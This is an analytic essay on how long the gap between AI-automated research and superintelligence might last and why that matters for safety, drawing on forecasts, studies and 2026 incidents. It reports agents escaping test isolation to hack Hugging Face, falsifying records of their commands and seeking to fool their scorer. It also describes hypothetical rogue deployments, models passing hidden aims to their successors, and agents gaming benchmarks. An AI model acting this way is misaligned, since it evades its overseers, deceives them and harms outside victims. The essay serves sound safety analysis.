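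In the forecast behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the 2025 model, with median settings and improvements in taste alone, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling took a month, ten doublings would take about three months at the old ratio and 26 months at the new one. The group is very uncertain about the new ratio, though. Doublings get faster in 38% of its simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the older forecast. The full model also includes a growing supply of chips, which makes takeoff faster than the taste-only ratio suggests.

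When the model is run with the settings of Eli Lifland, one of its developers, superintelligence follows the automated coder within one year in 26% of simulations and within three years in 43%. The median interval is about five years. Lifland's personal forecast is shorter, with a 30% chance of less than one year, a 60% chance of less than three, and a median of about two years. His main reason is that the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. Kokotajlo's median is about a year and a half.

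The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) mostly revised when the interval would start and made only minor changes to the takeoff forecast. Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had seen AI coding improve faster than they expected.

A later update by the AI Futures Project dealt more directly with the interval, and some of its changes lengthen the interval while others shorten it. The group began to simulate the training run that a company needs before it can use a software improvement, which slowed takeoff and made very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland also raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, after seeing work by P-Zero Research. According to its preliminary results, Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model from July 2026, matches expert humans in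 research taste on tasks with checkable answers. A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, gave a 25% chance that an unforeseen series of steps would stretch the time from automated coder to AI that dominates top experts to at least six months.

Critics object that the model's results depend heavily on uncertain parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points to the parameter that sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Changing it can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project responded by estimating the arrival date in two other ways, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on AI companies' revenue. Both gave dates similar to those from the original method.

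That agreement makes the start of the interval somewhat less uncertain, but it doesn't help much in estimating the length. Nobody has yet observed fully automated AI research, so there is no trend to extrapolate. When the model came out, Kokotajlo said he trusted it less on takeoff speed than on dates, and that seems right.

### Chips for experiments

Automating research doesn't by itself provide more chips for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 about 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

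Davidson and Houlden assume that a shortage of chips would limit progress fairly mildly. They give labour and chips equal weight, so that 100 times as much labour speeds up progress about tenfold, before any loss from duplicated work, and they assume this relationship holds however much labour there is. But a company with a fixed stock of chips might eventually gain nothing from adding AI researchers, just as a haulage firm with ten lorries gains nothing from its thousandth driver. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well AI companies can substitute labour for chips, but their results were inconclusive.

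Better algorithms could reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips could run more experiments. Eth and Davidson consider this a plausible way around the limit on compute. The AI Futures Project adds that a company with enormous amounts of labour could shift to research that requires more thought and fewer experiments.

Small experiments might miss the most important algorithmic improvements if those improvements only work with large amounts of computing power. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms for the main training run have improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the scale of the largest models, but by only 1.5 a year at small scale.

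*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes an extreme case in which capability equals computing power multiplied by either algorithm quality or computing power, whichever is smaller. A company with 100 units of computing power doubles its AI's capability by improving its algorithms from 50 to 100, but further improvements add nothing until it gets more chips. A million brilliant AI researchers could therefore produce one large jump in capability, but would then have to wait for more chips to be made.

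### Training time

Training runs slow the loop in a similar way. Forethought estimates that retraining could make a software intelligence explosion take two or three times as long, which suggests a delay of months rather than years. Companies can also use some of each efficiency gain to shorten runs. If software becomes four times as efficient, a company could halve the length of its next run and still double its effective compute.

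Training time matters most for the fastest takeoffs. If six generations of AI separate early transformative AI from superintelligence, and each needs at least two weeks of training, the interval can't be shorter than twelve weeks, however quickly AI comes up with ideas. Twelve weeks of training would add little to a five-year interval.

### Chip factories and the wider economy

If software progress slows before superintelligence, the remaining progress has to come from more or better chips. Better AI earns money or attracts investment, which companies spend on the chips and data centres that make better AI possible. This loop can also reinforce itself, but each cycle involves ordering equipment, constructing buildings and connecting them to electricity.

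Suppose, for instance, that superintelligence requires a thousandfold rise in effective compute. If software can supply all of it, the rise might take months. If software stalls after a 30-fold gain, chips have to supply the remaining factor of about 33. The world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3 times a year, and at that rate the remaining increase would take about three years. If AI helped design and run the factories so well that the stock grew tenfold a year, it would take about a year and a half. These requirements are hypothetical, but they show how dependence on chip production can lengthen the interval from months to years.

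A software slowdown doesn't necessarily stop takeoff. Halstead thinks a takeoff of more than five years would look quite unlikely if forecasters accounted for automated hardware research. Lifland expects superintelligence within three years for much the same reason, even if improvements in taste don't accelerate by themselves.

Money and politics could slow this loop further. Cunningham and colleagues say economic growth might not keep up with the cost of ever larger AI investments. They also cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition in the United States led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such opposition would hardly affect a four-month software explosion on existing chips, but it could add years to a takeoff that needs new data centres.

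### Physical limits and uneven progress

Software can also run out of room to improve, and some parts of it will reach their limits much earlier than others. If a program already uses a chip at half its theoretical capacity, research can at most double its speed. Other parts of AI development have improved by factors of thousands and may continue to do so.

Overall progress can stall when only some parts of the process improve. Suppose that training a model has two steps, which each use 100 units of computation, and that AI researchers are good at improving only one of them. If they cut the computation for that step by a factor of a thousand, the total falls from 200 units to 100.1, so overall efficiency not quite doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of training much more than others, which they think will probably cause "growth spurts", in which progress speeds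 up for a while and then slows. The interval could contain several growth spurts, and a forecaster who extrapolated from the middle of one would expect superintelligence far too soon.

### Evidence from 2026

AI systems already do part of the work at AI companies, so researchers can look for early signs of the feedback loop. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the loop was already strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips.

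The Epoch Capabilities Index measures ability by combining many benchmarks into one score. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds an estimated 4.5 points or so to the score of the best models. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort are both estimated to have tripled each year recently, which makes *a*/*b* equal to 1. Acceleration then requires each doubling of efficiency to at least double the amount of effective research. Spread over 4.5 points, this requires each extra point to make research about 15% more productive.

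One estimate of how much each point adds comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early in that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive on average. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, less than 15%. At 9%, doubling the efficiency of algorithms increases effective research by only about half.

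Both numbers in this comparison are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would amount to only about 4% a point. But one estimate they cite has algorithms improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and the other figures stay the same, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, which 9% would exceed. The calculation is therefore only modest evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration hasn't started.

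Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been rising. In a METR (2026) research note, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Full automation would also change the calculation, since research effort would no longer depend on a fixed number of people doing the tasks AI can't.

AI companies' own figures show rapid growth in the use of AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compared Claude's choices with human researchers' choices at decision points in AI research. The Claude models of 2025 did better about half the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown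 a hundredfold in six months. An OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily use of coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 worth by late August.

These figures mostly measure activity, and it is hard to tell how much faster AI improves as a result. Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress, but its coding could still have sped up by much more than that. If coding takes up 40% of research labour and AI makes it four times as fast, the same staff can do about 1.4 times as much research overall. If progress rises with the square root of labour, progress is only about 1.2 times as fast. Lines of code may also exaggerate the gain if AI writes code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

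Direct tests of AI working alone have given less impressive results. METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors had made training 33 times as fast over 82 steps, at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each further 1% improvement, though that estimate is very uncertain. The Decoder reported that six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, started from an already highly optimised version and made only small contributions.

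The result fits *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), which compares an AI agent improving an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that reaches only the lower branches picks a lot of fruit at first and then gets stuck. A more capable robot might reach higher, so the test is better evidence about the AI of mid-2026 than about early transformative AI. But it suggests that a burst of easy improvements after each new model is weak evidence of lasting acceleration.

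AI research might also speed up without AI improving as much at other tasks. Algorithms are unusually easy to test, since a researcher can run two versions and see which trains faster. AI could become superhuman at improving algorithms while remaining worse than people at work where good results are hard to recognise or data are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. Superintelligence has to be broad, so the interval could last years even if the feedback loop in AI research were strong. It would be shorter if the narrow systems discovered how to learn new skills from very little data, because AI could then quickly catch up where it was weak.

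## How a short interval merges the two stages

People can use what they learn from human-level AI to make superintelligence safer, but only if they have enough time. They have to notice a fault, understand its cause, work out a correction and apply it to later systems. If AI goes from human level to superintelligence before they finish, the superintelligence will have the same fault.

### The two clocks

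Let *T* be the length of the interval, and let *R* be the time from the first visible sign of a fault to the day a correction is in use. People can correct a fault before the interval ends only if the first sign appears in the first *T* − *R* months. If *R* is three months, this window is the first month of a four-month interval, or the first nine years and nine months of a ten-year one. If *R* is longer than *T*, even a sign on the first day comes too late.

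If the interval is short, the two stages merge for practical purposes. Human-level systems still come first, but people face superintelligence with the safeguards they had when the interval began.

This assumes that development continues while people respond. A company could instead stop until it has corrected the fault, which would lengthen the interval by the time the correction takes. If every developer always did this, no correction would come too late, but a company will stop only for a fault it has noticed and takes seriously. An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 gives some idea of how long each step takes.

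### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models ran as agents, copies that work on a task by themselves with software tools. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from each other, but they exchanged messages through a server that supplied software packages, used that server to reach the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published afterwards.

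| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the start of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training tries to reach the internet through the package server and fails | −64 |
| 26 May | Agents succeed; around this time an internal team sees some of the messages and the forbidden internet use | −46 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | −14 |
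| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over the server, repairs it and resumes testing | −6 to −4 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 0 to 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it | 5 |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to link the attack to its own agents | 8 to 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 10 |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model mainly responsible | 14 |
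| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports | 46 |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run | 48 |

Noticing the fault took the longest. Eight weeks passed between the internal team's first sighting and the day OpenAI realized its agents were involved in the attack. In early July, OpenAI repaired a software flaw in the server, but the leaders in charge of incident response didn't yet see why the agents' messages mattered. Agents were back on the internet about a day after testing resumed. During the attack, they went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several of its computing clusters in under 13 hours.

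Understanding the fault was slow as well. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI for the inquiry they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra writes that they did not discover how hard the agents had tried to manipulate the records of their own actions until the second-to-last day. A four-day inquiry would therefore have missed this. In about 7% of the records the investigators had, an agent had pretended to run one command while running another.

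Even then, accounts of the agents' motive differed. According to OpenAI's report, the agents were looking for the answers to their test. Cotra writes that they already had a way to get the answers, and that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The right correction depends on the motive, because protecting the answers better would do little about agents that want to fool the scorer.

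The correction took most of the time after 20 July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (the part of training that rewards a model for successful work) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it held back its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that run restarted on 28 August and that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. OpenAI said it slowed down both because of the incident and because of early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. The 48 days therefore don't cleanly measure the response to a single fault.

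Training after the incident seems to have partly corrected this behaviour in the next model, Astra. OpenAI built a test that tempts agents to attack surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, attacked them in 56% of trials when run without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself and had just trained against the behaviour being tested. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Fortune (2026) reported that evidence emerged in early September that a different group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed.

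### How many responses fit into the interval

Laws take longer to work. Illinois' SB 315, an AI law signed in July 2026, requires audits from 2028, so the earliest audits would come about 18 months after the signing. Lawmakers also needed time to agree on the bill, and acting on an audit's findings would take more time.

The table counts how many complete responses of each kind would fit into an interval, one after another.

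| Response | Time taken | Four months | Two years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the attack to the restart of the largest run | 48 days | 2 | 15 | 76 |
| From the first sighting by staff to the restart | 94 days | 1 | 7 | 38 |
| From the signing of SB 315 to the earliest audits | about 18 months | 0 | 1 | 6 |

A four-month interval would allow a company to learn from a serious incident once or twice. If learning took 94 days each time, only incidents in the first four weeks would come early enough for the company to learn from them before superintelligence. A legislature starting from nothing would get no result in that time. In two years it could pass one law and see the first audits, but it would have almost no time to revise the law in response. Only the ten-year interval would give governments time to learn by trial and error.

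These counts could be too low, because a fault that does no visible damage could go unnoticed for much longer than the Hugging Face incident did. In that case, the agents overloaded a server, and the victim was a company that looked for intruders and disclosed the breach. The counts could also be too high, because OpenAI spent part of the 48 days building safeguards it can reuse. It now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up something worrying, and it estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the systems being monitored.

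Faster detection shortens only one part of the response. If OpenAI had recognised its agents on the first day of the attack, and everything afterwards had taken as long as it did, the response would have lasted 39 days instead of 48. Three responses, instead of two, would then fit into four months. An early enough alert might prevent an attack, but the company would still have to find out why its agents had attempted one.

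### How a fault can pass from one system to the next

The fault could survive because an AI system passes it on, as well as because people are too slow to remove it. Suppose training gives an early system an aim that its developers did not intend, and the company then puts this system in charge of much of the work on its successor, including preparing training data, writing the tests and helping to run the monitoring. If the system hides its aim, it can bias this work so that the successor shares the aim or serves it. The successor is more capable, so it can do the same to the system after it with less risk of discovery. The takeover then happens in the second stage, although its cause arose in the first.

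OpenAI has already seen a small, accidental case of one generation affecting another. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" model on 11 June, and that this model could use messages that earlier ones had left on the package server. According to OpenAI's report, the main model behind the attack was a research model of this kind, trained while the message board existed. OpenAI also reports that training had rewarded some agents for breaking out of bounds, which strengthened the habit. The earlier agents had left the messages because they needed files for their tasks, not because they planned to shape a successor.

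A deliberate version would start with what Cotra calls a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running inside an AI company without permission. She thinks it could recruit later, more capable models, try to keep them loyal, and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company handed over more of its work, the group could gain control of its AI development. In August 2026 she expected frontier agents to be capable of setting up such a deployment within about six months, though she does not claim that a takeover would follow by then. She also doubts that people will get another warning this clear, because agents that tried as hard to fool human investigators as these did to fool a scorer would leave less evidence.

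*AI 2027* describes the same process across a series of models. It is a fictional scenario, so it illustrates the mechanism but isn't evidence that it will happen. A company called OpenBrain uses each model to speed up work on the next. Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress 50% faster, and Agent-2 makes it three times as fast. By the time of Agent-3, the company has automated most of its research, and people find each model harder to supervise than the last. Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher, pursues its own aims while appearing to comply, and tries to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to it. In one ending, the company carries on despite signs of the problem. In the other, it slows down, confirms the deception and shuts Agent-4 off.

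In the main story, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at everything during 2027. AI 2027 treats a pace up to five times faster or slower as plausible, so the transition could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. Ten weeks would leave time for only one 48-day response. Over five years, OpenBrain could have spent a year examining each model before using it to build the next.

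An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are six systems in a row, and people have a 20% chance each month of discovering that the first is misaligned. Each successor hides the fault better, which halves the monthly chance of discovery. If each system lasts one month, the fault goes undiscovered in all six about 65% of the time. If each lasts ten months, that figure falls to about 1.4%. Most of the difference comes from the first system, whose fault people discover 20% of the time in one month and 89% of the time in ten.

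The example assumes that people find more faults when they have more time. If people found faults only by running a fixed set of tests on each new system, the slower company would do no better than the faster one. The longer interval helps if researchers use the extra months to look for faults in new ways, or if misaligned systems sometimes make revealing mistakes during ordinary work.

### The argument that the first attempt must succeed

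Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that no amount of practice on weaker systems removes the central difficulty, which is that alignment methods must work the first time developers run an AI that could take over if it were misaligned. Engineers normally get things right by failing and trying again, and they can do this with AI too weak to take over because people survive its failures. If the methods fail on a system that can take over, nobody will be left in a position to improve them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot bring back for repair.

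*Takeoff*, a textbook chapter, argues that people might get only one chance to make AI safe if takeoff is fast, because many present safety methods rely on testing a system, finding problems and fixing them. For example, when someone tricks a language model into ignoring its rules, the developer can patch the next version. In a fast takeoff, the developer might have to find every such weakness in advance.

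The textbook's argument weakens as the interval gets longer, but Yudkowsky and Soares's mostly doesn't. Ten years of work with human-level systems would still end in a first attempt with a system that could win. A longer interval would give people more practice before that attempt. Whether the practice helps depends on how much the first dangerous system differs from the last safe one, and on whether the lessons carry over.

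### The claim that the interval is irrelevant

Some people expect only months between AI that beats humans at everything and AI that is overwhelmingly superior, but think the length of this period doesn't affect how to approach alignment. They expect everyone to be dead before either milestone if nobody has solved alignment.

A takeover requires certain abilities, such as hacking, planning and coordination between copies. Because AI's abilities are uneven, it might have enough of these before it beats humans at everything. An argument about what happens after AI reaches that point would then be irrelevant.

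The claim is plausible if the interval begins when AI surpasses people at every task. It is much less plausible if the interval begins when AI can do much of AI research, because the systems these people worry about are then likely to appear during the interval. The Hugging Face incident partly fits the second case. AI that still had clear weaknesses broke into a real company, which shows that dangerous abilities can come early, but people shut it down and nothing about the incident was irreversible.

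The claim does identify the period that matters most for learning, which runs from the first systems that show the relevant faults to the first that could take over. That period could be much shorter than the interval or begin before it. Even if superintelligence were ten years away, takeover could become possible in the second month, leaving little of the interval for learning.

### Whether progress can be fast and still gradual

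One reply to both arguments is that a fast takeoff can still be smooth, as *Takeoff* explains. If effective compute rises tenfold each month and a new system is built each time, no system has more than ten times the effective compute of its predecessor. The first system able to take over would then resemble one that people had already run and survived. Even Paul Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual takeoff, gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to the blog essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

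The reply to the claim of irrelevance is fairly strong. If ability grows in small steps, the first systems that could take over would only just be able to, and might well fail. Weaker misaligned systems would probably have done visible damage earlier. A misaligned system could wait until it was sure to win, unless it expected to become obsolete first. In a fast takeoff it might expect that within a month, so it would have to act early or make sure that its successor shared its aim. Of these two options, only an early attempt would give people a warning.

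The small steps between systems are a weaker reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, because one system's resemblance to the next helps people only after they have finished studying the first. If a new system arrives every month and people take 48 days to respond to a fault, the correction for each system is ready only in time for the one two steps later, which has a hundred times the effective compute.

AI can also do much of the work of responding. OpenAI's research organisation was already using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026, by the company's own count, and early transformative AI would supply far more. Suppose half of a 48-day response consists of work that AI can do ten times as fast, such as searching records and writing fixes. The response then takes about 26 days, and a four-month interval has room for four responses instead of two. The other 24 days remain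 however fast the AI becomes, so the interval never has room for more than five. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck in research generally. In a response to misaligned AI, these might include decisions to halt a costly training run, agreements with other companies, and tests that take a fixed time to run.

AI labour could shorten even those tasks if people let AI systems make the decisions. That would be the fastest response, and a reasonable one if people had good grounds to trust the systems. But the systems investigating a fault may be the ones that have it. OpenAI could ask outsiders to read its agents' records because the agents had not hidden much from human readers. If a company had to rely on Agent-4 to find out what was wrong with Agent-4, a million extra researcher-years would not help. The company would have to use weaker systems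 it trusted more, or people working at human speed.

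## How a longer interval can lower the risk from superintelligence

If the interval lasts years, a company has time to let people check its systems at human speed. But the extra time makes superintelligence safer only if people use it to learn from the systems they already have, to get AI to do safety research, or to build institutions that can check what developers are doing.

### Lessons from earlier systems

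A long interval would give researchers years to study expert-level systems, which are much closer than current models to the ones that could take over. To learn from a system's failures, researchers need it to fail while people can still switch it off. With luck they find a correction, and otherwise they get a better idea of what to look for. At present they practise on fairly weak models. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that misalignment in these models is often easy to catch, because the models write down what they intend or do something obviously deceptive.

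Lessons from earlier systems apply to a later one only if its faults resemble those researchers have already seen. The faults must have similar causes for the old corrections to work, and similar signs for researchers to notice them.

This condition has held for some kinds of deception, at least on a small scale. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studied a small language model that, under pressure, would state things it had reason to know were false. The training method that worked best against this also worked on a model 4.5 times as large.

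The condition fails for behaviour that appears only once a system could succeed at takeover. For example, a series of systems might all want power but behave well whenever an attempt to seize it would fail. If none could succeed during the first nine years, they would pass every test, and researchers would conclude that their training methods work. If a system in the tenth year could succeed, it would try, even though its aims were the same as its predecessors'. Researchers would have learned nothing about this fault in nine years of study because no system had shown it.

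Giving an AI a real chance to take over would show whether it would try, but the experiment is too dangerous to run. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith agrees in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), but he thinks other experiments can still be useful. He gives the example of a man called Bob, whom he knows well enough to be confident that Bob won't stab him with a butcher's knife, even before handing him one. The comparison seems too generous to AI, because people have handed each other knives for thousands of years and there is a long record of how people like Bob behave with them, while no AI has ever had a real chance to take over. Researchers can stage opportunities that look real to the system, but more capable systems will be better at recognising that they are staged.

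Old lessons can also become less useful when the technology changes. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview from July 2026, Kokotajlo says there might be several paradigm shifts on the way to superintelligence. If companies replaced language models with something quite different in the sixth year of a ten-year interval, researchers might have only four years of relevant experience by the end.

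### AI systems as alignment researchers

Carlsmith thinks people should first aim for AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as top human experts, instead of aligning a superintelligence directly. He calls such an AI an "alignment MVP", after the software term "minimum viable product". Building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would itself qualify, and he expects it to be much easier. It would give people fast and plentiful help with the rest of the problem, but they would still have to supply computing power, good examples of alignment research to train it on, and enough time to use the help.

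Researchers began to test parts of this idea in 2026. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an AI agent that reduces faults such as political bias in language models with little human involvement. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents research how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents did better than human researchers. Progress on this problem could matter a great deal later, because people supervising a superintelligence would be the weaker party.

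In August, Chen and colleagues reported results on ten faults:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief;
- deception;
- making claims that a source doesn't support;
- concealing uncertainty;
- social bias;
- violating privacy;
- power seeking;
- reward hacking, or exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants;
- obeying harmful requests that someone has disguised;
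- obeying instructions hidden in data.

For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, chose a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked. Another AI system checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks.

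Chen and colleagues scored each method on each benchmark by the share of the gap between the original model's performance and perfect performance that it closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score than an ordinary average when results are uneven. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps would score 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. They also disqualified any method that significantly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

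The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. The top method for each fault also improved on the original model's result on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to suggest ideas. They supplied 30, covering seven of the ten faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%.

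Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130 at the study's rate of $4 an hour each, not counting chips. Paying a human to come up with one idea could cost $1,200.

The comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were probably lucky. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. On the other four, the agents still needed only 8.6 hours to outscore the best human idea.

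Another of their tests is closer to what would happen during the interval, because the agent worked on a model stronger than itself. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of Anthropic's alignment training. The improved model scored 65% on an audit of all ten faults, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging, but Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points, two points corresponds to algorithms about 1.4 times as efficient. A tenfold increase in efficiency between generations would correspond to about fifteen points.

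Chen and colleagues first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They later dropped "reliably" from the title and limited it to "well-characterized" failures, which fits the evidence better. The agents had benchmark scores to improve and could get new results quickly. They would have had no score to improve for a fault too new to have a benchmark. Faults that appear only when an AI works on something for days would take far longer to test, and Chen and colleagues worry that alignment might then improve more slowly than capability. They also didn't test whether the corrections survive a long period of further training.

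Monitoring also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became the reported method for any fault, but these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### Research that is hard to check

Some alignment research has no benchmark to improve. Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. For some research, they can check whether a number went up. In ordinary science the questions are less exact, but experiments and mathematics have settled many disputes. In what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and much thinking about the future, people can only think about the work and argue over it. Alignment involves all three kinds. Progress in reducing a model's rate of sycophancy can be measured, but deciding whether the evidence as a whole shows that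 the next system is safe to build is partly conceptual.

AI labour helps less with conceptual research because people have trouble telling good work from work that merely persuades them. If AIs produce a thousand arguments that a system is safe, and people can't identify the sound ones, the later ones add very little. Training can make this worse. Bowkis and colleagues note that AI trained for human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss. Its mistakes may also differ from human ones, and reviewers will have much more work to check.

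AIs that do research also tend to make the same mistakes if they share the same training. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next system isn't secretly working against its developers. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is initially a 50% chance that the system is working against them, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 20% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption, which would make them worthless as evidence, the probability is about 10%, a hundred times higher. This can happen even if none of the papers contains a careless mistake.

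Carlsmith proposes using the research people can check to improve their ability to check the rest. For example, they could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reach the same results. If a supervision method lets people judge physics work they don't fully understand, they have more reason to trust it in alignment. Automated researchers could run many such experiments. If people had to use AI systems that might be trying to sabotage them, Carlsmith would also rely mainly on work that people can check.

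This seems the most promising approach, though it doesn't remove the difficulty. Nobody can safely look up whether a superintelligence is aligned, the way a physicist can eventually look up the right answer in string theory. Bowkis and colleagues warn that an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error.

A commenter under *Can we safely automate alignment research?* says that capabilities research may be easier to automate because companies can measure its success by revenue and try again after a failure. If so, AI labour would widen the gap between what systems can do and what people know about their safety. A longer interval would help only if it came from holding back capabilities research while safety work continued. Carlsmith himself thinks such restraint would remain extremely important even after alignment research had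 been automated.

### Institutions

Auditors, reporting systems and international agreements can make it harder for a developer to hide a problem, or to skip a precaution because its rivals did. They need laws, money, trained staff and political will. Evidence from 2026 suggests that all three were still at an early stage.

The best example of an outside audit is the six-day inquiry at OpenAI, which came only after the Hugging Face attack. Illinois' audits don't begin until 2028, so a short interval might end before auditors learn which questions to ask.

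Incident reporting was incomplete in 2026. OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face attack, for example, but not about the German wiki page. Such gaps make patterns harder to see. If a fault causes a visible incident about once a year at each of ten companies, a single company will wait a year on average for its first example, but the ten would have one in about five weeks if they shared reports.

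International verification lets countries check that developers elsewhere are keeping to an agreement. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo argues that this is feasible because about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare to each other. He estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than ten billion dollars, and that verification might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. These are an advocate's estimates, and much of the equipment still needed developing in July 2026, when he was urging engineers to build and test verification devices.

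More time wouldn't necessarily produce an agreement. Kokotajlo's group gives its own plan for a verified slowdown, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. An agreement could also collapse after several years. The world would then have perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power for AI as when the agreement began, so a renewed race could be much faster than the original. Kokotajlo's group proposes destroying the added computing power if the agreement collapses, but that would require institutions that still worked.

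### Why each extra year tends to buy less

People usually solve the easier problems first. Suppose the systems that lead to superintelligence have ten faults that are easy to find, ten that are moderately hard and ten that are very hard. Each year, researchers have a 90% chance of finding each remaining easy fault, a 30% chance for each moderately hard one and a 3% chance for each very hard one. The table gives the average number they would have found after different lengths of time.

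| Time | Easy faults found | Moderate faults found | Hard faults found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9.0 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 12.3 |
| 2 years | 9.9 | 5.1 | 0.6 | 15.6 |
| 5 years | 10.0 | 8.3 | 1.4 | 19.7 |
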